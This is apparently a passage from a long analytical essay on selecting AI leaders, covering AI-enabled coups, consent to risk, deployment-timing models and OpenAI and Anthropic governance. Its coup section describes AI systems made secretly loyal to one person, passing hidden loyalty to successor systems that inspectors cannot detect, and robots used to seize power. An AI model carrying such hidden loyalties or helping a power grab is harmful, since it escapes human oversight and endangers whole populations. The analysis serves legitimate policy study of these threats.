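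Self-doubt can't be a reason for all scrupulous people to refuse power, because somebody will run the AI companies, and people without such doubts will still apply. MacAskill prefers empowering others to empowering oneself, and favors ways of seeking influence that work better for people who are right, such as arguing in public. For people who do take powerful posts, self-doubt is a reason to accept limits on their power.

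### How AI could let a few people seize power

A mistake about someone's character matters much more if nobody can remove that person afterwards. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make a leader impossible to remove, even in established democracies. Every dictator so far has needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. AI systems that did their jobs would remove that protection.

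A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could have its AI systems make the next generation secretly loyal to her. Each generation would pass that loyalty on to the successors it designed, eventually including the systems that run an army's robots, and the army's inspectors might be unable to detect it. Or a few people could keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

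They might not need much of a lead. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimated 40% chance that, once AI has fully automated AI research, better software alone will bring three years' worth of progress within four months. They also wouldn't need the whole army, because a small force can succeed if the rest of the army stays out of it. In 1967, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

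Success at alignment doesn't remove this danger. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, Friederich (2023) argues that AI systems that always try to do what their operators want would create catastrophic risks of their own, mainly by concentrating power in those operators. This is a country-scale version of the bad principal problem, in which an AI system faithfully serves someone with bad aims.

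A bad principal may start with good intentions. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotter is someone who at first wants only a moderate amount of power. They list several possible motives, including a belief that not seizing power would lead to a global catastrophe, which is closer to how a worried altruist thinks than to how an ordinary businessman does. They illustrate this with an invented character, Nathan Reeves, whom the US government puts in charge of a single national AI project with very broad authority. Reeves could tell himself at every stage that he was preventing something worse. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will turn his work into weapons, he makes every later system secretly loyal to him. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves's robots surround the White House and he declares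 himself head of state.

Choosing leaders for their good values could make such events more likely. People who trust a leader's motives may not insist on the audits and vetoes they would demand of a stranger. A leader who believes that trillions of future lives depend on her also sees a far better reason to break the rules than one focused on next year's profits. But a leader who cares about the future may fear tyranny enough to limit her own power and that of her successors. Davidson and colleagues cite George Washington, who gave up the presidency after two terms. They make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power, and the story about Reeves is not evidence that many would.

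The risk is worth guarding against because the result could last so long. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), another essay by MacAskill, points out that rulers have always died without being able to lock in the values of the people who came after them. A ruler with advanced AI could train a system to enforce a constitution, store copies of it in many places, and occasionally reload the original to check that later versions hadn't drifted. The first ruler's values might then stay in force indefinitely. Nobody could correct that ruler's mistakes, which is a strong reason to be wary of MacAskill's own argument that one decision-maker could do better than many.

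### Risking lives without asking

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares a company that releases a dangerous AI system to a reckless taxi driver. You are in the taxi with your family when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car, and you refuse. The driver at least asked you, whereas Sam Altman, then preparing to release GPT-5, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives Häggström thought Altman might be risking.

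It is harder to say what asking them would involve. In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto. If everyone on Earth had a veto over AI, nobody could deploy it, and the same rule would have stopped most of the technology that made people richer. Under any weaker rule, some people have to bear a risk they refused. Häggström therefore calls for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He wrote that nothing like this existed in 2025.

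This objection applies equally to the people now in charge and to anyone who might replace them. Nobody elected Mark Zuckerberg, and a more careful person put in his place by a like-minded network would have no better right to the job, though she would probably impose less risk on people who hadn't agreed to it. Waiting to deploy also leaves voters free to decide later, which they couldn't do after a catastrophe. But waiting also harms people who haven't consented, such as patients who die before a new medicine arrives.

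The network's claim is weaker when its values go beyond caution. Williams accuses effective altruists of being too open to handing the future over to AI. MacAskill gives the charge some support when he warns in his essay that people may give helpful, morally aligned AI too *little* influence over civilisation's most important decisions. A voter who welcomed a cautious chief executive might be appalled to learn that the executive agreed with MacAskill.

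In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaigning research group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp object to how longtermists reason. They argue that when even a small risk is multiplied by an almost unlimited number of future people, the result outweighs any violation of the rights of people alive now. Longtermism still looks neutral, they say, because everybody is against extinction. They accept that future people matter and that society should try to leave them a decent world. Häggström is much more worried about extinction than they are, but he has come to regard arguments about future generations as "an impractical detour", because the threat to people now alive is reason enough to act. If he is right, a network could look for leaders who take that threat seriously without asking what they think about the far future, and fewer people would object.

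### The backlash since 2023

The first major criticism of the safety network in Washington came from people who thought it was helping AI companies. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported for Politico on the AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy was funding. He described a network with ties to leading AI companies that was pushing policymakers to put an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda. Critics feared this would distract Congress from more immediate rules that would restrict technology firms, according to the Politico report as cited in Fortune (2023). Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, told Politico that the licensing system she believed Open Philanthropy wanted would entrench the few companies rich enough to comply (reprinted in The New American).

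In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies their funder had a stake in. The Horizon Institute, which runs the fellowship, replied that it did not screen applicants for ideology. Open Philanthropy, the funder, said it was separate from Horizon and had no say in whom Horizon chose, trained or placed.

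The critics had good evidence of access but much less evidence of influence. Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy's own fellowship placed someone with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, shortly before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. This shows that a fellow can end up close to an important decision, but not what Heinrich would have done without one. Raji's objection to licensing doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and it describes a real drawback of the remedy that Guest and colleagues propose for the dangerous valley.

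Hostility toward effective altruism grew in November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Altman and the investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' effective altruism. By September 2026 it had reached the White House. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described an effort by the president's allies to target Dario Amodei. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Amodei's company were backing groups that warn about AI. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), in a Stanford student newspaper, alleged that effective altruists had planned a campaign to win public support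 for a government-imposed slowdown.

Earlier critics accused the network of shielding AI companies from regulation, while later ones accused it of using government to hold those companies back. Critics can find evidence for either claim because the movement includes both Anthropic's early funders and some of the company's fiercest opponents. Coordinating a campaign is normal for advocacy groups and is objectionable mainly if they hide who is paying.

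The attacks on effective altruism have had little visible effect on policy so far. Within two weeks of Gold's report, the White House had signed its own safety accord with AI companies. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that critics saw the attacks as a distraction from growing public concern. The attacks have had a clearer effect on what people will admit to. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), many consider Amodei a key figure in the movement's early days, but he now denies any link to it. If leaders could be harmed by association with longtermist ideas, fewer will admit to holding them, and anyone selecting for long-term concern will find it harder to recognise.

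### Other ways to make the decision

MacAskill concludes that, other things being equal, it is better to build systems that distribute power than to gain power for oneself. Davidson and colleagues suggest ways to do this. AI companies would have strong, independent boards, and contracts between companies and governments would let either side veto an especially dangerous deployment. Armies would buy AI from several suppliers, and large groups of autonomous weapons would act only on orders that several people had approved.

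Distributing power can mean giving more people a veto or giving more people the technology, and these have opposite effects on deployment. Suppose each of five people has an independent 30% chance of wanting to release a dangerous system. If all five must agree, the chance of a release is about 0.2%. If any one of them can release it alone, the chance is 83%. Davidson and colleagues want more vetoes, but they also want several rival AI projects, since a single project would make a coup easier. They acknowledge that a single project could reduce racing and allow more spending on safety, but they would accept one only if other risks made it necessary.

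Time limits are another safeguard. Forethought recommends that major new institutions expire unless they are renewed. Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements, and its members started negotiating permanent ones five years later. This temporary arrangement helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A temporary mandate limits the harm from trusting the wrong person, provided that person can't use AI to stay in power after it ends.

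Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lot, so no network can fill them with its allies. In 2016 Ireland convened an assembly of 99 citizens, who heard experts on both sides of the abortion question and recommended legalisation. About two-thirds of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. France's 150-member assembly on climate change was less successful, because the government dropped or weakened many of its 149 proposals. Assemblies also need months, while a company may decide on a release within days, using secret technical evidence. An assembly would be better suited to setting rules in advance, including how much risk is acceptable, for a regulator to apply.

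Assemblies still represent only the living. A few countries have created offices to represent future generations, but those with real power have tended not to last. In 2001, Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations who could delay bills while he prepared an opinion, and it didn't replace him when his term ended. Hungary created an independent ombudsman in 2008 but reduced the post to a deputy position within a few years. The Welsh commissioner's office, created by a 2015 law, has survived, but the commissioner can only advise public bodies and review what they do. An official who could veto an AI release would face more powerful opponents than any of these officials did.

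### Would voters be more cautious?

Polls regularly find that more Americans are worried about AI than excited by it, and that far more would slow its development than speed it up. International surveys tend to find more excitement about AI in Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. If everyone at risk had a vote, the result might be less cautious than the American polls suggest.

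The chief executives of several leading companies also say they would like to go more slowly, so their stated opinions are close to the public's. The two groups differ in what they stand to gain. A chief executive who releases a system early may win a market, while most voters would get a slightly better product a few months sooner and face the same chance of dying as the executive. That should make voters more careful. But it is easy to tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, and people with that opinion still use the product, like Grace's customer who objects to what AI lawyers are doing to the world but hires one anyway. A general wish for slower development also doesn't show what risk people would accept in return for cheaper medicine or a higher income.

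We have less reason to think voters would give much weight to the far future. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US presidential election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparation, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about fifteen dollars of later damage. Those voters overlooked harm to themselves a few years ahead. A government that answered to them might still block an AI system that a company would release, because voters would also die in a catastrophe, but it would mostly be acting to protect people who can vote.

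## How far concern for the long-term future changes the risk a person accepts

A government that acts only for living voters might still accept considerable risk from AI, because most of those voters will die within a few decades and advanced AI might save them. Someone who also cares about later generations has less reason to hurry, since humanity could outlast every living voter by a very long time. A few simple models give a rough estimate of how much this difference changes the risk a person accepts.

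### A model of when to deploy

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) credits the simplest of these models to Damon Binder, who published it in 2021. Binder imagines a planner who can deploy a superintelligent system at any time. If the system is aligned, humanity is safe for good, and if it is unaligned, everyone dies. Each year the planner waits, there is a chance *b*, called the background risk, that something else destroys humanity, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Safety research also reduces *x*, the chance that the system is unaligned, by a fraction *d* each year.

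If the planner deploys after *t* years, the chance that humanity comes through is

*e*^(−*bt*) × (1 − *x*)

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the system is aligned. A little more waiting costs *b*(1 − *x*) a year, because humanity might be lost when the system would have worked. It gains *dx* a year, because the system becomes safer. The planner should wait while the gain is larger than the cost, which means until

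*x* = *b*/(*b* + *d*)

Suppose research reduces the danger, *x*, by 10% a year. A planner who guards humanity against a background risk of 0.1% a year waits until *x* is about 1%. Binder points out that most actors care more about their own survival, or that of their descendants or ideals, than about humanity's. A government that fears nuclear attack might put its own background risk at 1% a year and deploy once *x* fell to about 9%. If the danger starts at 50%, the first planner waits nearly forty years and the second about seventeen. The longer wait raises humanity's chance of success from about 89% to about 95%.

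In this model, even a planner who cares about humanity's long-term future would eventually deploy AI despite some risk of disaster. If safety research slowed until the danger fell by only 0.1% a year, she would accept a 50% chance of disaster. If research stopped altogether, she would accept any risk short of certainty, because the background risk would eventually destroy humanity anyway.

### Age, rivals and the threshold

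The same formula can show, with illustrative figures, how much a decision-maker's age might matter. Suppose a 45-year-old has a 0.3% chance of dying in the next year and a 75-year-old has a 3% chance, which is roughly right for rich countries. Each cares only about their own survival and expects aligned AI to cure disease and ageing. Each also has a further 0.1% background risk of dying in the global catastrophes that worry the far-sighted planner. The last column adds a 20% yearly chance that a rival deploys a catastrophic system first.

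| What the decision-maker is protecting | Background risk per year | Threshold with no rival | Threshold with a reckless rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 1% | 67% |
| Their own life, at 45 | 0.4% | 4% | 67% |
| A country that fears nuclear war | 1% | 9% | 68% |
| Their own life, at 75 | 3.1% | 24% | 70% |

Without a rival, the 75-year-old accepts about 24 times as much risk as the person protecting humanity. The 45-year-old looks almost as careful as the far-sighted planner, but she accepts more risk as she gets older. If her chance of dying doubles every nine years and the danger from AI starts at 50%, she deploys at about age 61, when the danger is still around 10%.

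When a rival is reckless, people accept nearly the same risk however much they care about the future. Even the person who cares about all future generations will deploy a system with a two-in-three chance of killing everyone, because she thinks waiting is worse. In a close race, changing one leader's values would therefore hardly change her decision. Selection can do much more at a company or government with a secure lead, and it can also help at the rival. If better appointments there cut the 20% to 2%, the far-sighted person's threshold would fall from 67% to 17%, and the 75-year-old's from 70% to 34%. Who runs the rival company could therefore matter more to a leader's decision than her own values do.

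The 67% figure also assumes that her aligned system would stop the rival. If a yearly risk *r* remains after a successful deployment, someone who wants humanity to survive for as long as possible on average should deploy at

*x* = (*b* − *r*)/(*b* + *d*)

If her system could do nothing about the rival, *r* would be 20% and her threshold would fall to about 0.3%. Going first would then add the risk from her system without reducing the risk from the rival. People who want to win the race to improve safety therefore need to explain convincingly what their system would do to the other systems, and whether they could do it without seizing power.

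The assumption that success would bring lasting safety is also a large one. In *High risk, low reward*, which Riley Harris summarises, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for reducing extinction risk is weaker when that risk is high. If other dangers continued to pose a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity would last another hundred years on average. Surviving the arrival of AI would then save a future not much longer than one lifetime, and someone who gave full weight to later generations would have little more at stake than someone who ignored them.

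### Bostrom's case for the living

In his own paper, Bostrom considers when to launch superintelligence if only people now alive count. This is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He therefore compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether and when to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

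He starts with a choice between launching now and never launching. People have about 40 years left on average. If successful AI kept everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching with a chance *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so the living gain on average from any risk below about 97%. Much of this comes from the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

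Few people have to choose between deploying AI now and never deploying it, so Bostrom next assumes that safety research reduces the danger over time. He applies the formula with a remaining risk to individual people. The background risk becomes 2.5% a year, the death rate for someone expected to live 40 more years, and the risk after success is 0.07%. If research reduces the danger by 10% a year, the threshold is about 19%, compared with 1% for the planner who guards humanity.

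Bostrom's planner waits 9.4 years if the danger starts at 50%, waits about eight months if it starts at 20%, and launches at once if it starts at 5%. She also launches at once if the danger is 95% and research makes no progress, because people alive today still gain on average from launching. The delays are longest when research makes slow but useful progress, because fast research needs little time and waiting doesn't help if research is hopeless.

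Bostrom then adds several things that people care about besides how long they live. Someone who discounts future years by 3% a year values a very long life less, so she waits longer to launch. With a starting danger of 20% and 10% yearly progress, her delay rises from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after success would be twice as good, she launches at once. If she also dislikes risking years she already expects to have, she waits 1.1 years. With all three changes, 10% yearly progress and a starting danger of 50% or more, she launches when the danger has fallen to about 21%. If research instead halves the danger every year, she waits until it is about 4%.

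The most detailed version separates the time before anyone has a fully capable system from the time after. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study it directly and use it in their work. In most of his scenarios, the danger falls by 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause then usually lasts from a few months to a few years. Bostrom sums up his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because in many cases people alive today would also gain if a fully capable system arrived sooner than it otherwise would.

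Bostrom also considers a planner who doesn't know how dangerous the system is but can test it. Her best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He notes that this helps only if decision-makers are willing and able to change their plans in response to the results. A board might learn more about whether a candidate would do so from how she has handled unwelcome test results than from her views on future generations.

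Among people alive today, an earlier launch better suits the old, the sick and the very poor, who have less to lose and may not survive a delay. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, would usually shorten the best delay for the population as a whole. Bostrom thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, because grandparents would wait for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren would want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

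One of his footnotes describes a problem with selecting patient leaders. Suppose the people in charge are never very old or very ill, and always do best by waiting a few decades. By the end of that time, new leaders may have taken over who have the same reasons to wait a few decades more. Competition would normally prevent such repeated delays, but a single dominant project or an international body might never launch, even though each group of leaders sincerely meant to. Anyone who fills such a body with patient people needs a plan for ending the delay.

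### Objections to the paper

Bostrom did more than almost anyone to popularise the case for protecting future generations from extinction, so the paper surprised many of his readers. Häggström (2026), in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that such a paper lets its author deny responsibility. If people complain that its recommendations are reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what follows from one moral view. Häggström still holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving future generations for later work, which he might not have time to do.

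Häggström also objects that Bostrom mostly counts people's welfare and not what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and thinks they would probably find the question mad. He adds that the paper never mentions consent, which he would want from at least a solid majority of the world's population. He is particularly worried that Dario Amodei will read the paper and feel encouraged to go faster. If that happens, it could be an example of moral argument influencing an AI company's chief executive in the opposite direction from the one advocates of value change usually want.

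Bostrom has answered similar criticisms from others online. He said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be one part of a more complicated view, or one group of members in a "moral parliament", where several theories share the decision. He defended working out what each theory implies, as philosophers often do, and said his earlier papers on future generations were further from how governments decide. Governments spend much more on the living than on people centuries from now. The paper warns that a badly managed pause could push development into secret military projects or become a permanent ban, and says that its results do not support any particular policy by themselves.

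His critics replied that giving future people less weight is very different from not caring whether humanity ends. The survey by Schubert and colleagues partly supports both sides, because most of the Americans surveyed did not at first see extinction as uniquely bad, but many more did after thinking about the long term.

Even modest concern about extinction would make Bostrom's planner much more careful. With 10% yearly progress, his planner launches at a 19% risk. Suppose she also cares about humanity's survival for its own sake, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. If she values humanity's long-term survival as much as everything the living would gain from success, her threshold at the start falls to about 11%. If she values it ten times as much, the threshold falls to about 3%, and at a hundred times as much, to just over 1%.

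One reader found an awkward consequence of another footnote, in which Bostrom says that the risk of death can also mean the expected share of humanity that AI would kill. On that reading, his simplest model implies that a system certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years would be worth launching, because it would give an average of 42 years per person, compared with the 40 that people now have left. Almost everyone would call this mass murder. A gamble that everyone shares equally is less unfair, but the example shows that adding up years of life leaves out something important about how people may treat one another.

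Other readers asked why the choice was between superintelligence and ordinary ageing, when people could put more effort into longevity medicine. Bostrom agreed that progress there would make longer delays worthwhile, as one of his scenarios already shows. If the danger is 80% when the system becomes available and death rates stay as they are, the best pause is about six years. If medicine had already cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause would be 18 years, or 34 with a lower discount rate. A funder who wants self-interested leaders to be patient might do well to fund ageing research.

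### How much growth is worth a risk of extinction?

Economists have mostly asked how much danger people should accept in return for becoming richer. Charles Jones of Stanford published the best-known analysis in 2024. In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and society can stop using it at any time. Society should continue as long as

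*g* > *δv*

where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, and *v* is the value people put on a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with *v* at about 6. Since 10% is more than 6 × 1%, society begins by using AI. But as people get richer, they need another luxury less and have more to lose by dying, so *v* rises and they eventually stop.

In Jones's model, when society stops using AI depends mostly on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing (logarithmic utility), society uses AI for 40 years, which makes people about 55 times as rich but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra wealth loses its value somewhat faster, society stops after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4%. Bostrom notes that society in this model accepts far more risk if AI also makes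 people live longer, since extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra possessions do. This helps explain why Bostrom's own thresholds are so high.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, look at a single gamble. Society can develop AI that takes over the economy and makes it grow much faster, with some chance that the AI is misaligned and kills everyone at once. Or it can go on without such AI, with growth of 1.75% a year and no risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, the highest acceptable risk is

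1 − (ln *c* + *g*/*ρ*)/(ln *c* + *G*/*ρ*)

where *c* is consumption today, *g* and *G* are growth without and with AI, and *ρ* is the discount rate, the rate at which people give less weight to later years.

If AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year, a planner with a discount rate of 5% accepts a 34% chance of extinction. At 1% she accepts 69%, and at 0.2% she accepts 88%. In this model, people who care more about the distant future accept more risk, because most of the benefits of faster growth come late and they give those more weight. The result reverses if AI kills everyone later. With the same growth, a planner with a 5% discount rate would choose AI even if it were certain to end humanity after about 30 years. At 0.2% she would want humanity to survive for at least 267 years first.

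The apparent conflict with Binder's model arises because the planner here can't wait for the technology to become safer. She has to choose between a risky AI and none at all, and she believes no other danger threatens a world without it. A patient planner who could wait would usually prefer a safe AI in twenty years to a dangerous one now. Anyone who asks leaders about the long-term future should therefore also ask what alternatives they think they have.

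Growiec and Prettner also consider a planner for whom extra wealth loses its value faster. She accepts at most about a 13-in-a-million chance of extinction, and they conclude that society might often do better not to develop such AI. Their claim that the world spends far too little on AI safety is better supported, because even the planner who accepts a large gamble would pay a lot to reduce the danger. The 13-in-a-million figure depends less on AI than on how they measure wellbeing. Their figures imply that people already have more than 99.99% of the wellbeing that any amount of wealth could bring them, so the planner has almost nothing to gain by gambling. On Jones's figures, unlimited wealth could still raise wellbeing by about a sixth, and a similar planner would accept up to about a one-in-seven chance of extinction for it.

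Both papers suggest that attitudes to risk can matter at least as much as patience. Growiec and Prettner point out that a few heads of leading AI companies may make this decision for everyone, and that their past success in business suggests they are less cautious than most people. A board that chose a leader for her concern about the far future, but ignored her willingness to take large risks, might appoint someone who accepts more danger than an ordinary person would.

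### Would the two outlooks really disagree?

Many people who worry about AI think concern for the long-term future makes little practical difference. As long as safety research is reducing the danger quickly, waiting benefits both people who care about future generations and people who care only about the living. In a 2023 debate on the EA Forum, one participant guessed that a longtermist should stop waiting when another year would reduce the danger by less than 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. The participant put the threshold at about one percentage point for someone who cares only about the living and thinks extra years of life and extra wealth matter less the more a person has. The participant expected the two to make similar decisions in most cases.

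We can check this by comparing the thresholds in the table for Bostrom's basic planner, who counts only the living, and a planner who guards humanity against a background risk of 0.1% a year. In both cases, the danger starts at 50% and the planner has no rival.

| Yearly fall in the danger | Planner who counts only the living | Planner who guards humanity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launches at once, at 50% | Waits about 170 years, to 9% |
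| 10% | Waits 9 years, to 19% | Waits 38 years, to 0.9% |
| 50% | Waits 4 years, to 3% | Waits 8 years, to 0.1% |
| 90% | Waits 1.7 years, to 1% | Waits 3 years, to 0.04% |

In every row but the top one, the two planners agree on what to do first, so a company deciding whether to launch this year would get the same answer from either if research was going well. They disagree about when to stop waiting, and the disagreement is enormous if research is slow. It also matters more than it appears to in the bottom rows. When research halves the danger every year, Bostrom's planner leaves humanity with about a 3% chance of extinction. Waiting four more years would nearly remove that chance, while exposing humanity to a background risk of less than half a per cent.

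The chief executive whose system needs six more months of work has an easier choice. If the work would remove the danger completely, she should wait whenever the danger is greater than the background risk over those six months. That threshold is 0.05% for someone protecting humanity and about 1.25% for someone with the average living person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying, so the two would disagree only about dangers between those figures. If her safety researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, concern for the living, including herself, would be enough for her to accept the delay, provided it outweighed what her company would lose. None of these models includes the private gains and losses that decide the matter for Grace's project leader.

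How much a delay improves safety is also far from certain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading company that can fall at most a year behind schedule before a rival overtakes it. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then repeats its planned development, using any spare computing power for more safety research, the chance falls to 8%. Customers lose about 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. Anyone in the table above would accept that loss for that reduction in risk, however little they cared about future generations.

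But Gan calculated the 8% using the lowest productivity of safety research at which this plan keeps both the danger and the delay within their limits, and the productivity figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. If the reduction is much smaller than assumed, the danger after a year could still be very high. The company would then have to choose between launching anyway and letting the rival overtake it, and the planners' values would matter much more. Two people with the same values could also reach opposite decisions if one expected research to halve the danger every year and the other expected it to remove only 1%.

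### Does caring about the far future favour aligned AI?

All these models assume that a takeover by unaligned AI would end everything valuable. Some people who care a great deal about the far future disagree. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, an AI that replaced humanity might build a civilisation of its own, which could last as long as a human one and contain far more minds.

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who co-founded the automation company Mechanize, has made the most careful argument of this kind. He starts from total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the most wellbeing, whoever has it. An AI's satisfaction therefore counts as much as a person's, and the value of the future depends on how many conscious beings there will be and how well their lives will go. Whether AI systems want what humans want matters only if it affects those two things.

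Barnett sees no strong reason to think that aligned AI would do better on either count. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and human ancestors, so he doubts that it is rare or needs a human designer. AI systems learn from human writing, so even those that don't share people's aims will probably pick up many human ideas about what is valuable. Humans are not utilitarians, and if they controlled advanced AI, Barnett expects they would spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families, and create conscious machines only when these were cheaper or more useful than unconscious ones. On this view, alignment research might do about as much harm as good.

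Barnett doesn't conclude that alignment is worthless, because two other moral views support it much more clearly. One puts great weight on preserving the human species. He rejects this view because it favours a species for its own sake. The other is concern for people alive today, whom aligned AI would protect and enrich. He finds this view appealing, but it leads him to oppose long delays, as it led Bostrom's planner to do, because people alive today would lose so much by waiting.

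Paul Christiano took a less hopeful view of unaligned AI in 2018. Many people feel they should be glad for AI descendants whatever those descendants choose to do, and he thought this came from comparing AI to children. He thought it was just as accurate to compare AI to the companies people create. An automated PepsiCo might spread through space and maximise something like profit, and he found it far from obvious that this would be worth anything. But he didn't rule out that some unaligned AI would be a good successor to humanity, and he thought the question deserved serious work. People who could identify such a system could build it as a last resort if alignment proved too hard.

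The threshold model shows how far this dispute matters for deployment. Suppose a future under unaligned AI would be worth a fraction *w* of a future under aligned AI. The planner who guards the long-term future then waits until

*x* = *b*/((*b* + *d*)(1 − *w*))

In the 2023 debate, the participant who expected the two outlooks to agree guessed that unaligned AI would achieve 10% to 30% of what was possible. With a background risk of 0.1% and 10% yearly progress, this raises the threshold from 1% to between 1.1% and 1.4%, which makes little difference. At *w* = 50%, the threshold is 2%. The planner accepts large risks only when unaligned AI is nearly as good as aligned AI. At *w* = 90%, she accepts about a 10% chance that the system is unaligned, and at 99% she launches regardless of the risk.

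Some prominent technologists seem close to that end of the range. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, who would in time outgrow it. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. Larry Page's argument with Musk was about the same question. These people care about the long term, and may think about the distant future more than most executives.

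A board that looked only for concern about the long-term future could therefore appoint someone who would wait decades to make a system safe, or someone who would see little reason to wait. To tell them apart, it would have to ask candidates whether they would mind if AI replaced humanity. A candidate who also cares about people now alive is a safer choice on this point, because she would count the deaths of eight billion people against launching the system, however well the AI's own civilisation turned out.

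## Whether safety-minded founders and directors kept control at OpenAI and Anthropic

Even a board that vets candidates well may appoint someone whom others can overrule or force out. OpenAI and Anthropic are the main tests of whether safety-minded people can keep power. The founders of both companies feared that AI could cause a catastrophe, and they wrote unusual rules to deny investors the final say. At OpenAI, four directors used those rules to dismiss the chief executive, but three of them lost their seats within five days. Anthropic's founders still run their company, but they have loosened some of their promises about how they would use that control.

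### The powers OpenAI gave its board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and its founders soon fell out over who would control it. Altman testified in 2026 that Musk had pushed early on for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Musk left the board in 2018.

The next year OpenAI needed more money than donors would give. It created a company that could offer investors a limited share of future profits, and put the charity's board in charge of that company. The directors' duty was to the charity's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. They could dismiss the chief executive and choose their own successors. They could also decide when OpenAI had built human-level AI, which Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover. Investors had no votes, and OpenAI warned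 them that it might be wise to think of their investment as a donation.

Open Philanthropy was already represented on that board. Its 2017 grant of $30 million, paid over three years, was more than a fifth of the roughly $130 million OpenAI raised in total donations as a charity. Open Philanthropy (2017) described the grant as the start of a partnership in which Karnofsky and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. It expected this partnership to do more good than the money. It also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI employees, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

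Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, though it is hard to tell what they would have done without him. While he was on the board, OpenAI created its for-profit company and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, more than thirty times the grant.

By 2020 people with strong concerns about AI risk held senior posts at OpenAI. Dario Amodei ran research, Daniela Amodei ran safety and policy, and Karnofsky was a director. But the Amodeis and five colleagues left to found Anthropic, and Karnofsky had to give up his seat in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, his wife, was president of a competitor. The founding of Anthropic therefore removed much of the influence that the safety network had built at OpenAI, although Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, joined the board in 2021.

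### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left OpenAI's board during 2023, and the remaining six couldn't agree on replacements. Three of them worked at the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. Removing Altman took four votes, so all three independent directors and Sutskever had to agree.

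In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, Toner testified that the effort to remove Altman began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about him (Robertson and Lopatto 2026). In an earlier deposition, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, drawing largely on material from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

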